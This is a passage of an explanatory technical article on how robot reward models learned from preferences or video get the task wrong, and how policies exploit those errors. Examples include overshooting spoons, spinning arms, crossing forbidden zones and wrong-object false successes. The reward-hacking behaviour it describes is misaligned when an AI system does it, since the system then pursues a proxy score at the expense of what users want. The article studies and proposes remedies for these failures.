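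The real reward network had about forty inputs and was more complicated than $x$. To see what it had learned, Tien and colleagues calculated how its output would change if each input rose slightly. The output rose with the spoon's forward position at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would start to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. This fits the robot's behaviour well. A more direct test would replace the signed difference with the plain distance and check whether the overshoot disappears.

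### The spinning arm and the circling scratcher

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In test comparisons, the learned reward had correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But it gave the spinning arm a high score because of joint speed, which is not part of the true reward but was slightly correlated with it in the training data.

A small mistaken reward for speed can become decisive because speed varies so widely. Suppose the learned reward is minus the distance in centimetres plus 0.1 times the speed. If speeds in the training data never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.5, as much as being half a centimetre closer to the target, and rarely changes a ranking. An arm spinning at 200 gains 20 points, which more than makes up for being 15 cm from the target. Reacher's reward model also rewarded torque at one joint, which it should have penalised,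 and movement away from the target along one axis.

The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch. Its reward model had given too much weight to the movements of two joints and had learned a signed difference instead of a distance. The true reward is harder to learn for this task because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact and doesn't press too hard.

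The network received all the measurements needed to work out whether the robot had just made a valid scratch, but scratching still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. An extra input stating this directly did help. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple relations that hold throughout an attempt more readily than a rule that combines many measurements, each of which matters only in some circumstances. However, an engineer has to define a scratch to provide the extra input, and people use preference learning largely to avoid writing such definitions.

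### Irrelevant inputs, imperfect labels and hidden food

Eight of Reacher's 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues call these distractor features. Policies improved steadily as the researchers removed them, and removing all eight improved performance drastically. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which the reward model needs. An engineer can therefore delete every irrelevant input and still get a reward that uses a relevant one wrongly.

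They also imitated four kinds of imperfect user. One chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to the early part of an attempt, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies did much worse with these labels, although accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. In one set of experiments, the first kind of user mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. These errors fall mostly on close comparisons. This user picks the worse attempt 27% of the time when the two differ by 1 point of true reward, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5 points.

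The user who skipped pairs left out comparisons between two poor attempts. This was enough to ruin the policy, even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with complete labels. A policy has to improve on poor behaviour during training, so it needs a reward that ranks poor attempts correctly.

In another experiment, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% when its reward model could observe everything to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also could not observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot could feed someone without observing the food, but its reward model needed to observe the food to learn what feeding was. The 97.3% success rate is much higher than the 60.3% in the main results, and Tien and colleagues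 do not explain the difference. The feeding failure therefore seems less consistent than the scratching one.

Making the reward network larger did not reliably help. To find out why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures how much two reward functions differ over a chosen set of situations. A distance of 0 means the two are equivalent. The table gives each learned reward's distance from the true one.

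| Reward model | In the comparison data | In situations reached during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels from the random user | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. In both experiments, the learned reward that matched the true reward better on the comparison data matched it worse in the states the policy visited.

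### How optimisation leaves the data behind

Here the training process itself causes the distribution shift, whereas in most of the earlier cases someone changed the situation, for example by moving a camera or asking for a different cup. In the spoon example, the highest score in front of the head is 0, at the mouth, and every higher score is behind the head. A policy trained to maximise $x$ will therefore leave the region the data cover, and a better optimiser will take it further.

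Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator network to tell situations in the comparison data from those reached during policy training, and used it to estimate the shift between them as a KL divergence. In feeding, the shift was 45.7 when the reward model could not observe the food and 4.7 when it could. In scratching, it was 15.6 without the extra input and 8.6 with it. The measure is only a rough guide to how well a policy will do, since removing the distractors from feeding increased the shift from 4.7 to 7.0 without any clear effect on performance.

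Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse. The researchers subtracted the discriminator's estimate of the shift from the reward, at four strengths. They believe the policy found ways to exploit the discriminator's errors as well, since the discriminator is itself a learned function, trained in advance and then left unchanged.

### Asking better questions

If the policy exploits gaps in the data, people could fill them by comparing examples of its new behaviour. In the spoon example, one comparison might be enough. A person shown a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth and another 5 cm in front of it would choose the second, whereas $x$ predicts they would choose the first.

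Tien and colleagues tried this in what they call a preliminary exploration. In each round, they took 10 attempts from the latest policy, used the true reward to compare them with each other and with the original attempts, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a very low error on test comparisons, but the policy was still poor. Fresh comparisons can help in other tasks, as Christiano and colleagues had found in Pong.

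Another approach is to choose more carefully which recorded attempts to ask about. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studied this in six simple grid worlds with planted correlations. In three of them, an agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

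Their method, IMPEC, maintains a list of attempts in order of preference and extends it in three steps:

1. A reward network that also estimates its own uncertainty picks the recorded attempt whose place in the list would tell it most.
2. A person compares that attempt with a few of those already in the list until its place is clear.
3. The computer infers how the new attempt compares with all the others. If it beats the fifth attempt, it must also beat the sixth and everything below.

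Finding a place among 30 attempts takes about five answers if each one halves the remaining list, and this yields 30 comparisons.

In a grid world with lava, policies trained on IMPEC's rewards had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of questions. IMPEC's average was also higher on the other five tasks, though only slightly on two of them. With only five runs per task, most of this evidence is weak. In another test, with 25 runs of each method, the policy failed twice with IMPEC and six times with ordinary preference learning, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). Ordinary preference learning matched IMPEC's consistency only with ten times as much data.

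The third step reduces the number of questions, but one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated answers fairly low and list this sensitivity to errors as a limitation. The questions can also only cover recorded behaviour. If no recorded agent ever stopped away from the goal, no ordering of the attempts would show that calm water is irrelevant.

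A person could also say why they prefer an attempt. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated an arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. With numerical inputs, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when they swapped the colours. In their method, a language network turns the stated reason, "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers $\psi$, and the reward model splits its description $\phi$ of each attempt into two parts:

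$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the first part, which lies along the reason, account for the preference, and pushes the second part to contribute equally to both attempts. The model was also trained on a second task, placing the larger cube, in which the reason was the same but the larger cube was always blue. Picking accuracy with swapped colours rose to 82%, compared with 60% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons.

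Hwang and colleagues generated the labels and the reasons automatically, so they don't know how well the method works with reasons that people give. The method also might not help the feeding robot much. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" is a true and sensible reason, but it fits $x$ and $-\lvert x\rvert$ equally well for every attempt that stays in front.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aim the questions at whatever earlier teaching left unclear. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then identifies features that the demonstrator seems to have neglected, such as how close a coffee cup comes to a person. It discards what it inferred about those features and asks about pairs of movements that differ in them. In simulation, after five questions, the learned rewards were on average 13.0% better than those from a standard method of choosing questions.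 In a study with 12 people, this approach improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to attend to.

The reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features that the designers chose, including plain distances to objects. The robot learns only the weights, so it could not have made the feeding robot's mistake of treating a signed difference as a distance.

### What labels from a formula leave out

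Tien and colleagues labelled pairs of attempts with a formula that can rank any two, however similar, except where they deliberately added noise. Real users can't always tell which of two similar attempts is better, and they may also want something the formula omits.

Replacing the formula with people often makes little difference on ordinary benchmarks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with computed labels and 75.5 with human ones, although the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap with ratings from eight people. However, neither experiment was designed to detect misidentification.

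The kind of error matters as well as the number. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated users whose mistakes depended on particular features of the behaviour. A leading method for handling noisy labels did much worse in some of these settings, and a method with no protection against noise outperformed it in most settings.

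People can also disagree with the formula without making a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward in some comparisons, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. In *PrefCLM* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Assistive Gym's feeding task on a real arm with ten participants. They began with a policy trained on the benchmark's reward, then adapted it to each person's comments, such as a request for slower movement or a more natural, curved path to the mouth. Participants were more satisfied with the adapted policies. The benchmark's formula, which Tien and colleagues treat as the truth, therefore covers only part of what someone being fed would want.

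### Accurate human labels and a closed drawer

The closest later test with human labels, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), is more worrying than the benchmark averages. Bakshi and Bose compared pairs of clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer. When they could decide between the clips, their choices matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. A reward model trained on 300 of these comparisons predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy.

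They used the reward to plan rather than to train a policy. At each step, the computer generates 256 short sequences of movements, which are variations on what a cloned policy would do, and scores them with the learned reward. The robot then carries out the first movement of a weighted average of the sequences. In a gentle search all the sequences have similar weights, while in a hard search the best-scoring ones dominate. The cloned policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs, and gentle search opened it in all 20. Hard search failed in all 20 of its runs, with the arm pulling at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Hard search with the true reward opened the drawer every time, so the planner did not cause the failures.

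The problem came from the 55 of 300 comparisons that the person could not decide. When Bakshi and Bose ordered every pair by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they instead left out the 55 undecided pairs and ordered the rest correctly, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among sequences that differ only slightly, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hardest to make. Tien and colleagues' random user, whose errors were also mostly on close pairs, may have done harm for the same reason.

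Bakshi and Bose also show why accuracy on held-out comparisons gives no warning. One reward model, trained on 500 computed labels, predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly. Among the planner's own candidate sequences, however, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. They therefore propose testing the reward on those candidates. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and if $c$ is the share that the learned reward orders the same way, the estimated correlation is

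$$\hat\rho=\sin\!\left(\pi\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

Agreement on 75 pairs gives about 0.71, and the planner may search fairly hard. Agreement on 50 or fewer gives zero or less, and the planner stops searching and averages its candidates with equal weight. When the true reward was used for the ranking, this rule kept the planner from searching on the reward learned from human labels, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs.

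Comparing the planner's own behaviour also helped in training, unlike in Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 computed labels on attempts by the planner, the planner opened the drawer under hard search in 8 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20, and the average true reward rose from 504 to 834. The two experiments used different tasks, optimisers and ways of retraining the reward, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

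All of this was in simulation, and the two researchers supplied the human labels themselves. In their last check, they varied who ranked the 100 pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward also did the ranking, the planner relied too heavily on the reward and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. It also did so with the first person's rankings once the calculation accounted for the roughly 70% of pairs that person had called ties.

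## Visual rewards that miss what the user cares about

The feeding robot's reward model had the measurements it needed but combined them wrongly. When a reward is computed from camera images, the error can arise earlier, in the encoder, the network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. No reward computed from those numbers can account for something the user values if the encoder has left it out, and the reward may come to depend on details the encoder has kept that do not matter to the user.

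Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, call this the representation alignment problem. They write $\phi_H(s)$ for what a person attends to in situation $s$ and $\phi_R(s)$ for the robot's description of the same situation, and score the agreement between the two as

$$\psi=-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\,\dim(\phi_R)$$

$F$ is the set of weights that best recovers the person's description from the robot's. The first term penalises whatever $F$ can't recover, and the second adds $\lambda$ for every number in the robot's description.

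*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that cleans a kitchen counter. Its owner wants it to move cups one at a time, push food scraps in large groups and stay away from an expensive espresso machine. In a simplified version, the robot has to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. A person judging this considers the distance from the goal and whether anything is in the zone. If the robot's description contains only the distance, no choice of $F$ can recover whether anything is in the zone. If it contains both, plus the colour of the counter, recovery is perfect but the colour adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Nobody can compute the score for a real user, because $\phi_H$ is in the user's head, but it defines what an encoder should achieve.

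### Why crossing the zone can earn more reward

A common way to get a reward from video is to train an encoder to measure progress. Tian and colleagues compared their method with one of this kind, temporal cycle-consistency, trained on 500 demonstrations. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, then finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. It adjusts the encoder until this process returns to the starting frame. The encoder therefore learns whatever distinguishes the early, middle and late stages of a task. The reward is minus the distance between the encoder's descriptions of the current image and an image of the finished task.

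An object's distance from the goal is an excellent guide to the stage of the task. Whether the object is in the forbidden zone doesn't help identify the stage if all the demonstrators keep out of the zone, because that feature then has the same value in every frame. More demonstrations of the same kind won't change that.

In the simulation, the user's true reward at each moment is minus the object's distance from the goal, minus another 2 points if the object is too close to the zone. Suppose an encoder measures the distance from the goal perfectly and nothing else, and the shortest route goes through the zone.

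| Route | Distance at five moments | Moments in the zone | Progress reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the zone | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | −10 | −14 |
| Around the zone | 4, 3.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The progress reward is higher for the route the user dislikes because that route is quicker. Tian and colleagues also found, in example videos, that the progress reward was high when the robot got nearer the goal but violated the user's preference. This differs from the feeding robot's reward misidentification because here nobody asked for judgements.

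Choosing a different training task for the encoder doesn't solve the problem. Bobu and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and concluded that engineers who use such proxy tasks are designing the tasks by hand instead of the features. Encoders trained with more direct human supervision tended to match people better, but required more human effort.

### Spending the user's answers on the encoder

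Tian and colleagues' method, representation-aligned preference-based learning (RAPL), has three steps:

1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. Training adjusts the encoder until the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is.
3. The robot earns reward for producing images that match, in the encoder's description, those in a video of preferred behaviour.

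For the second step, they use the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of rewards. If $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the best, second and worst videos and $d$ is the distance between two videos, the model gives the ranking the probability

$$P=\frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

With an untrained encoder, the two distances might both be 1, which gives a probability of 50%. If training changes them to 0.5 and 2.5, the probability rises to 88%.

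A user might rank a run around the left of the zone first, a run around the right second and a run through the zone last. To fit this ranking, the encoder has to treat the first two runs as similar and the third as different, which is what the user wants. Inferring similarity from a ranking is harder to justify when all three runs are poor and fail in unrelated ways, because the ranking is then weak evidence of which two are alike.

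Ordinary preference learning uses the same kind of answers to train a network that outputs a reward directly. RAPL uses them only to train the encoder, and calculates the reward with a fixed formula. In most of the experiments, the encoder was ResNet-18, a network trained to classify photographs. The researchers retrained only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers, so RAPL could only recombine features that the network already extracted.

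### Matching two videos by optimal transport

Two videos rarely run in step, so comparing the first frame with the first and the second with the second could be misleading. Optimal transport is a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here each frame carries an equal share of its video's weight, and the cost of moving weight from one frame to another is the distance between their descriptions. With two frames in each video, every frame has a weight of ½. Suppose the costs are:

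| | Preferred video, frame 1 | Preferred video, frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's video, frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot's video, frame 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Pairing first with first and second with second costs ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15, while the opposite pairing costs 0.85. The optimal plan, $\mu^*$, is therefore the first pairing. The robot's reward for its frame at time $t$ is minus that frame's share of the cost:

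$$r(o_R^t)=-\sum_{t'}c\big(\phi_R(o_R^t),\,\phi_R(o_+^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

where $o_R^t$ is the robot's image, $o_+^{t'}$ is an image from the preferred video and $c$ is the distance between their descriptions. In the example, the second frame earns −0.1.

Now suppose the robot's second frame shows the object in the forbidden zone. An encoder that has learned to represent the zone might place this frame 0.9 away from both preferred frames, and the reward would drop to −0.45. An encoder that measures only progress would leave the cost at 0.2 and the reward at −0.1. The formula is the same in both cases, so the difference in reward comes from the encoder.

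In practice, Tian and colleagues used an approximation that is quicker to compute and spreads each frame's weight over several others. They also supplied ten demonstrations of preferred behaviour and matched each of the robot's attempts to the closest demonstration.

### Results with a simulated user

The researchers first tested RAPL in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional simulator. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL's policies succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding the zone and about 60% of the time at a second task, pushing two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. Policies trained on the true reward did about as well. When the researchers removed the preference for grouping, so that only progress mattered, RAPL did about as well as the progress encoder.

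They then simulated a robot arm that had to push two objects together across a table. Robots trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, again similar to those trained with the true reward, while no other learned reward led to a success rate much above 10%. Several of the other rewards used the same optimal-transport formula and the same demonstrations with a different encoder, so RAPL's advantage over them came from its encoder. The progress encoder failed because pushing one object alone also brings the image closer to that of the finished task.

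To compare the rewards themselves, the researchers scored 100 videos with each one and calculated its rank correlation with the true reward. The correlation is 1 when both rewards put the moments of a video in the same order.

| Reward | Grouping | Grouping with coloured clutter | Grouping with a different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct prediction from preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
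| Encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The same encoder, adapted to images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Encoder trained to recognise photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Encoder trained on video filmed by people wearing cameras | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The encoders in the last four rows learned from large image or video collections but not from the user's preferences, and their rewards were almost unrelated to what the user wanted.

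RAPL also needed fewer rankings than direct prediction. It succeeded about 65% of the time with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct prediction improved with 300 triplets, but Tian and colleagues report that RAPL with 150 still outperformed it by 75%. That must be a relative figure, because RAPL succeeded only about 70% of the time, so direct prediction's success rate was roughly 40%. The comparison somewhat favours RAPL, because it had the ten demonstrations as well as the rankings.

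In the test with clutter, the table held cubes and longer blocks in red, green and the same blue as the goal region. The user wanted the long blocks pushed together and didn't care about colour. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the other methods again stayed at around 10% or below. This shows that RAPL can cope with irrelevant variation in colour. A harder test would use a colour that always accompanies the right answer in training but later stops doing so.

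A formula generated all these rankings, so they contained none of the mistakes or changes of mind that a real person's rankings can have. The policies received the true positions of the objects, and only the reward used images. The researchers chose this setup to separate differences between rewards from differences in the policies' visual perception. A robot that also acted on camera images could learn additional shortcuts, like those the driving networks and VLAs learned.

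### A crisp packet held by the edge

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a camera-based policy for a real robot arm on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks, recorded in several styles. The arm could complete the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. It squeezed a crisp packet in the middle, which might crush the crisps, although the user wanted it held by the edge. It picked up a cup by touching the inside instead of using the handle. It also gripped a fork by the tines or dropped it from too high up instead of placing it gently in a bowl.

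Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, which are slow on a real robot, so the researchers used direct preference optimisation. This method adjusts a policy to make the preferred of two movements more likely and the other less likely, without trial and error. But it needs many rankings, and collecting 200 for one task took about a day. The researchers therefore asked the user for only 20, trained RAPL's encoder on them, and used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings to train the policy.

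For each policy, the user graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of the objects per task. The table gives the share graded good.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Crisp packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 real rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct prediction, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
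| Direct prediction, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Progress encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the three tasks, RAPL and the hand labels both score 0.67, against 0.27 for the original policy. The claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human rankings is based on this result, but the average hides a shortfall on the fork. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials out of 15, so most of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance, including RAPL's lead over the progress encoder on the crisp packet and over direct prediction from 60 rankings on the cup. The improvement over the original policy is much larger, at roughly 30 good trials out of 45 compared with 12.

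### The right frames in the wrong order

Optimal transport matches frames by similarity, regardless of when they occurred. If a robot did everything in the preferred video backwards, every frame would still have a match and the total reward would be the same. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which one agent moves clockwise around a small grid, as in the demonstration, and another moves anticlockwise and gets the same reward.

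Their alternative, ORCA, estimates the probability that the robot has reached each stage of the demonstration in the right order. Let $m_j(t)$ measure how well the robot's image at time $t$ matches frame $j$ of the demonstration. The probability $K_j(t)$ that the robot has covered the first $j$ frames in order by then is

$$K_j(t)=\max\big(K_j(t-1),\;m_j(t)\,K_{j-1}(t)\big)$$

The reward is the coverage of all the demonstration's frames except the last, multiplied by how well the robot's current image matches the last frame. One task is to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle. Suppose the demonstration has two frames, "stick in hand" and "bottle pushed", and each of the robot's two images matches one frame with a score of 0.9 and the other with a score of 0.1.

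| Robot's order | Reward at moment 1 | Reward at moment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick, then bottle | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Bottle, then stick | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.18 |

Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated arm tasks, using one demonstration per task. They had sped up most of the demonstrations by five to ten times. Policies trained with ORCA scored half as much as the expert on average (0.50), compared with 0.04 for optimal transport and 0.11 for a version of it that allows only pairings at similar times.

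On the stick task, an arm trained with ORCA from the start also learned a shortcut, pushing the bottle without picking up the stick. It began close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early frames, then collected most of the reward from the later ones. Training first with the time-limited version of optimal transport prevented this.

These experiments used an encoder taken straight from photograph recognition, so they show a fault in the matching but don't test how well the matching would work with RAPL's encoder. Huey and colleagues also suspect that their encoder responded more to the arm's general motion than to details such as whether the gripper lined up with the object, so even a reward that accounts for order still needs an encoder that represents what matters for the task.

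### Rankings with a misleading pattern

RAPL's encoder learns what matters from rankings, but rankings can contain spurious correlations too. Hwang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the red and blue cubes using camera images instead of numbers. When they swapped the colours, the accuracy of ordinary reward models fell from 83% to 17% on picking up the cube and from 100% to 5% on pulling it. Guessing would give 50%, so the models had learned to prefer a colour. Training on four tasks with opposite colour schemes raised accuracy after the swap to 53% and 59%, and adding stated reasons raised it to at least 96% on both.

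The cue can also be in the background. In another test, the preferred clips of a pushing task all had a blue background and the rejected ones had a grey background. When the backgrounds were swapped, the model chose correctly 23% of the time, compared with 79% for the better version of the paper's method.

Hwang and colleagues didn't test RAPL, but it would probably fail in the same way. If every good video is blue and every bad one grey, an encoder that measures blueness satisfies the rankings by placing the good videos close together and the bad ones far from them. In their simulations, Tian and colleagues chose videos with an even spread of good, middling and bad behaviour. This helps provide enough bad examples, but it doesn't separate bad behaviour from whatever else the bad videos have in common.

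Collecting stated reasons may take less work than it sounds. In the version with numerical inputs, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78% accuracy on swapped colours in the cube-picking task, compared with 54% when no reasons were given. Varying the wording of the reasons improved the result slightly.

### What an attention map leaves out

To explain why direct prediction did badly, Tian and colleagues mapped which parts of the image contributed most to each encoder's output. With 150 triplets, direct prediction's map highlighted the robot's arm and the background. With 300, it shifted slightly towards the objects. RAPL's map highlighted the objects, the point of contact and the goal.

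The maps fit the explanation but can't prove it. Each map shows the average of the encoder's 32 outputs at every patch of the image. If a patch raises one output by 3 and lowers another by 3, the changes cancel in the average, and the patch looks unimportant even though it affected both outputs substantially. A map also shows where the network gets information, but not what information it gets. A bright patch on a long red block fits a reward that depends on the block's shape as well as it fits one that depends on its colour.

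Hwang's swapped colours are better evidence than the maps, because they change one factor and show whether the output follows. The test with a different robot arm comes close to this. If direct prediction relied on the arm's appearance much more than RAPL did, a new arm should have lowered its correlation with the true reward more. The correlation fell by about a fifth for both, from 0.38 to 0.31 for direct prediction and from 0.59 to 0.47 for RAPL. These averages have no stated margin of error, and a new arm also moves differently, so the results don't refute the explanation, but they support it less than the maps seem to.

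### Progress rewards in 2026

Progress rewards have become more common since RAPL appeared. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), engineers can use them to train policies, monitor robots, filter training data, choose between planned actions and recover from failures.

Recent reward models still have the problem seen with the forbidden zone. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose models on videos of real robots that people had scored. When people rated one run higher than another, the models agreed 72–77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the run high rewards.

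The training of one of the three, ReWiND, shows how this can happen. ReWiND learns to score frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames as $t/T$, so the target score halfway through is 0.5 whatever the robot is doing. It also learns to give zero to artificial failures made by altering successful videos, but these don't resemble real robot accidents. A common test has the same flaw. It checks only whether a model's scores rise in step with time in expert videos, so a model that output the elapsed time would pass perfectly.

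The researchers propose showing reward models examples of real failures. They tried this with one of the three reward models, which uses GPT-5 as the judge. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding images of the failures raised the model's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. One objection is that failure videos can never be enough because cameras can't record forces or touch. The researchers reply that people judge these runs accurately without that information.

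Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) trains a network on videos of people to predict how objects will move next, then rewards the robot when the objects it handles move in the predicted direction. If the people in the videos moved objects around a zone, the network predicts motion around it too, and the robot gets less reward for cutting through. But a crisp packet may follow the same path whether the gripper holds its edge or its middle, so this reward could miss a preference about where to hold it.

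*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) gives each short sequence of movements five scores, for progress, correctness of the goal, quality of handling, safety and steadiness. If the safety score is low, the overall score can't exceed 0.339 out of 1, however much progress the robot has made. A cap like this would deal with the forbidden zone if the safety score covers it. The designers compute the scores from contacts, positions and movements, so they have to decide in advance what counts as safe or as good handling.

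### Telling the robot what matters

Users can also use words to correct the robot's description of a task. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model edits the list of features that a robot's reward depends on. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds distance from the laptop, broadens this to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight each feature should have. The edits add missing features and remove irrelevant ones, which addresses both errors that Bobu and colleagues describe.

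In simulated navigation tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, the method scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that can only add features scored 0.69, and a language model asked to rewrite the list in one go scored 0.78. Twelve people then used the method to correct a simulated arm towards preferences the researchers had set, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They rated it significantly higher than the add-only method for understanding what they meant. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The features are also code that uses the properties and positions of known objects, so the method avoids having to extract them from an image.

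Asking each user for enough feedback to shape a whole encoder, as RAPL does, may not be practical. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead trains one encoder on unlabelled behaviour collected across many users, freezes it, and uses preference labels only to fit a separate reward for each group of users. This makes better use of sparse and noisy labels. But the paper notes that unlabelled behaviour doesn't specify which features the encoder should preserve. If the encoder drops the gripper's position on the packet, a user who later wants the packet held by its edge can't get that preference into the reward, however many labels they provide.

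## A reward model that raises success and wrong-object failures together

A reward fitted to one task or one user needs new labels for the next, as Luo and colleagues' success classifiers did. To avoid this, several groups in 2026 trained general reward models, which score how well a robot in a video has followed a written instruction. An engineer can use the same model to train a robot on a new task without labelling anything.

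### Scoring any task from video

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to score the end of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot videos show successes, so they created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. The training set has 45,072 examples, including some real failures that people had scored.

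Their benchmark contains 2,831 examples whose scores people checked. The larger of their two models, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale. They then used its scores as the reward for training a real robot arm, and ran 20 test trials per task.

| Reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
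| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts also produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that held-out accuracy is an effective guide to how well a reward will work in training.

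In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos covering 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame, and learns to pick the better of two videos. To make the scores depend on the instruction, they sometimes paired an instruction with a video of a different task and set the target progress to zero.

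A real arm controlled by π0 improved from 20% to 85% success on one task in 45 minutes or less with Robometer as the reward, but reached 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to false successes. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had done something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

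### The wrong drawer

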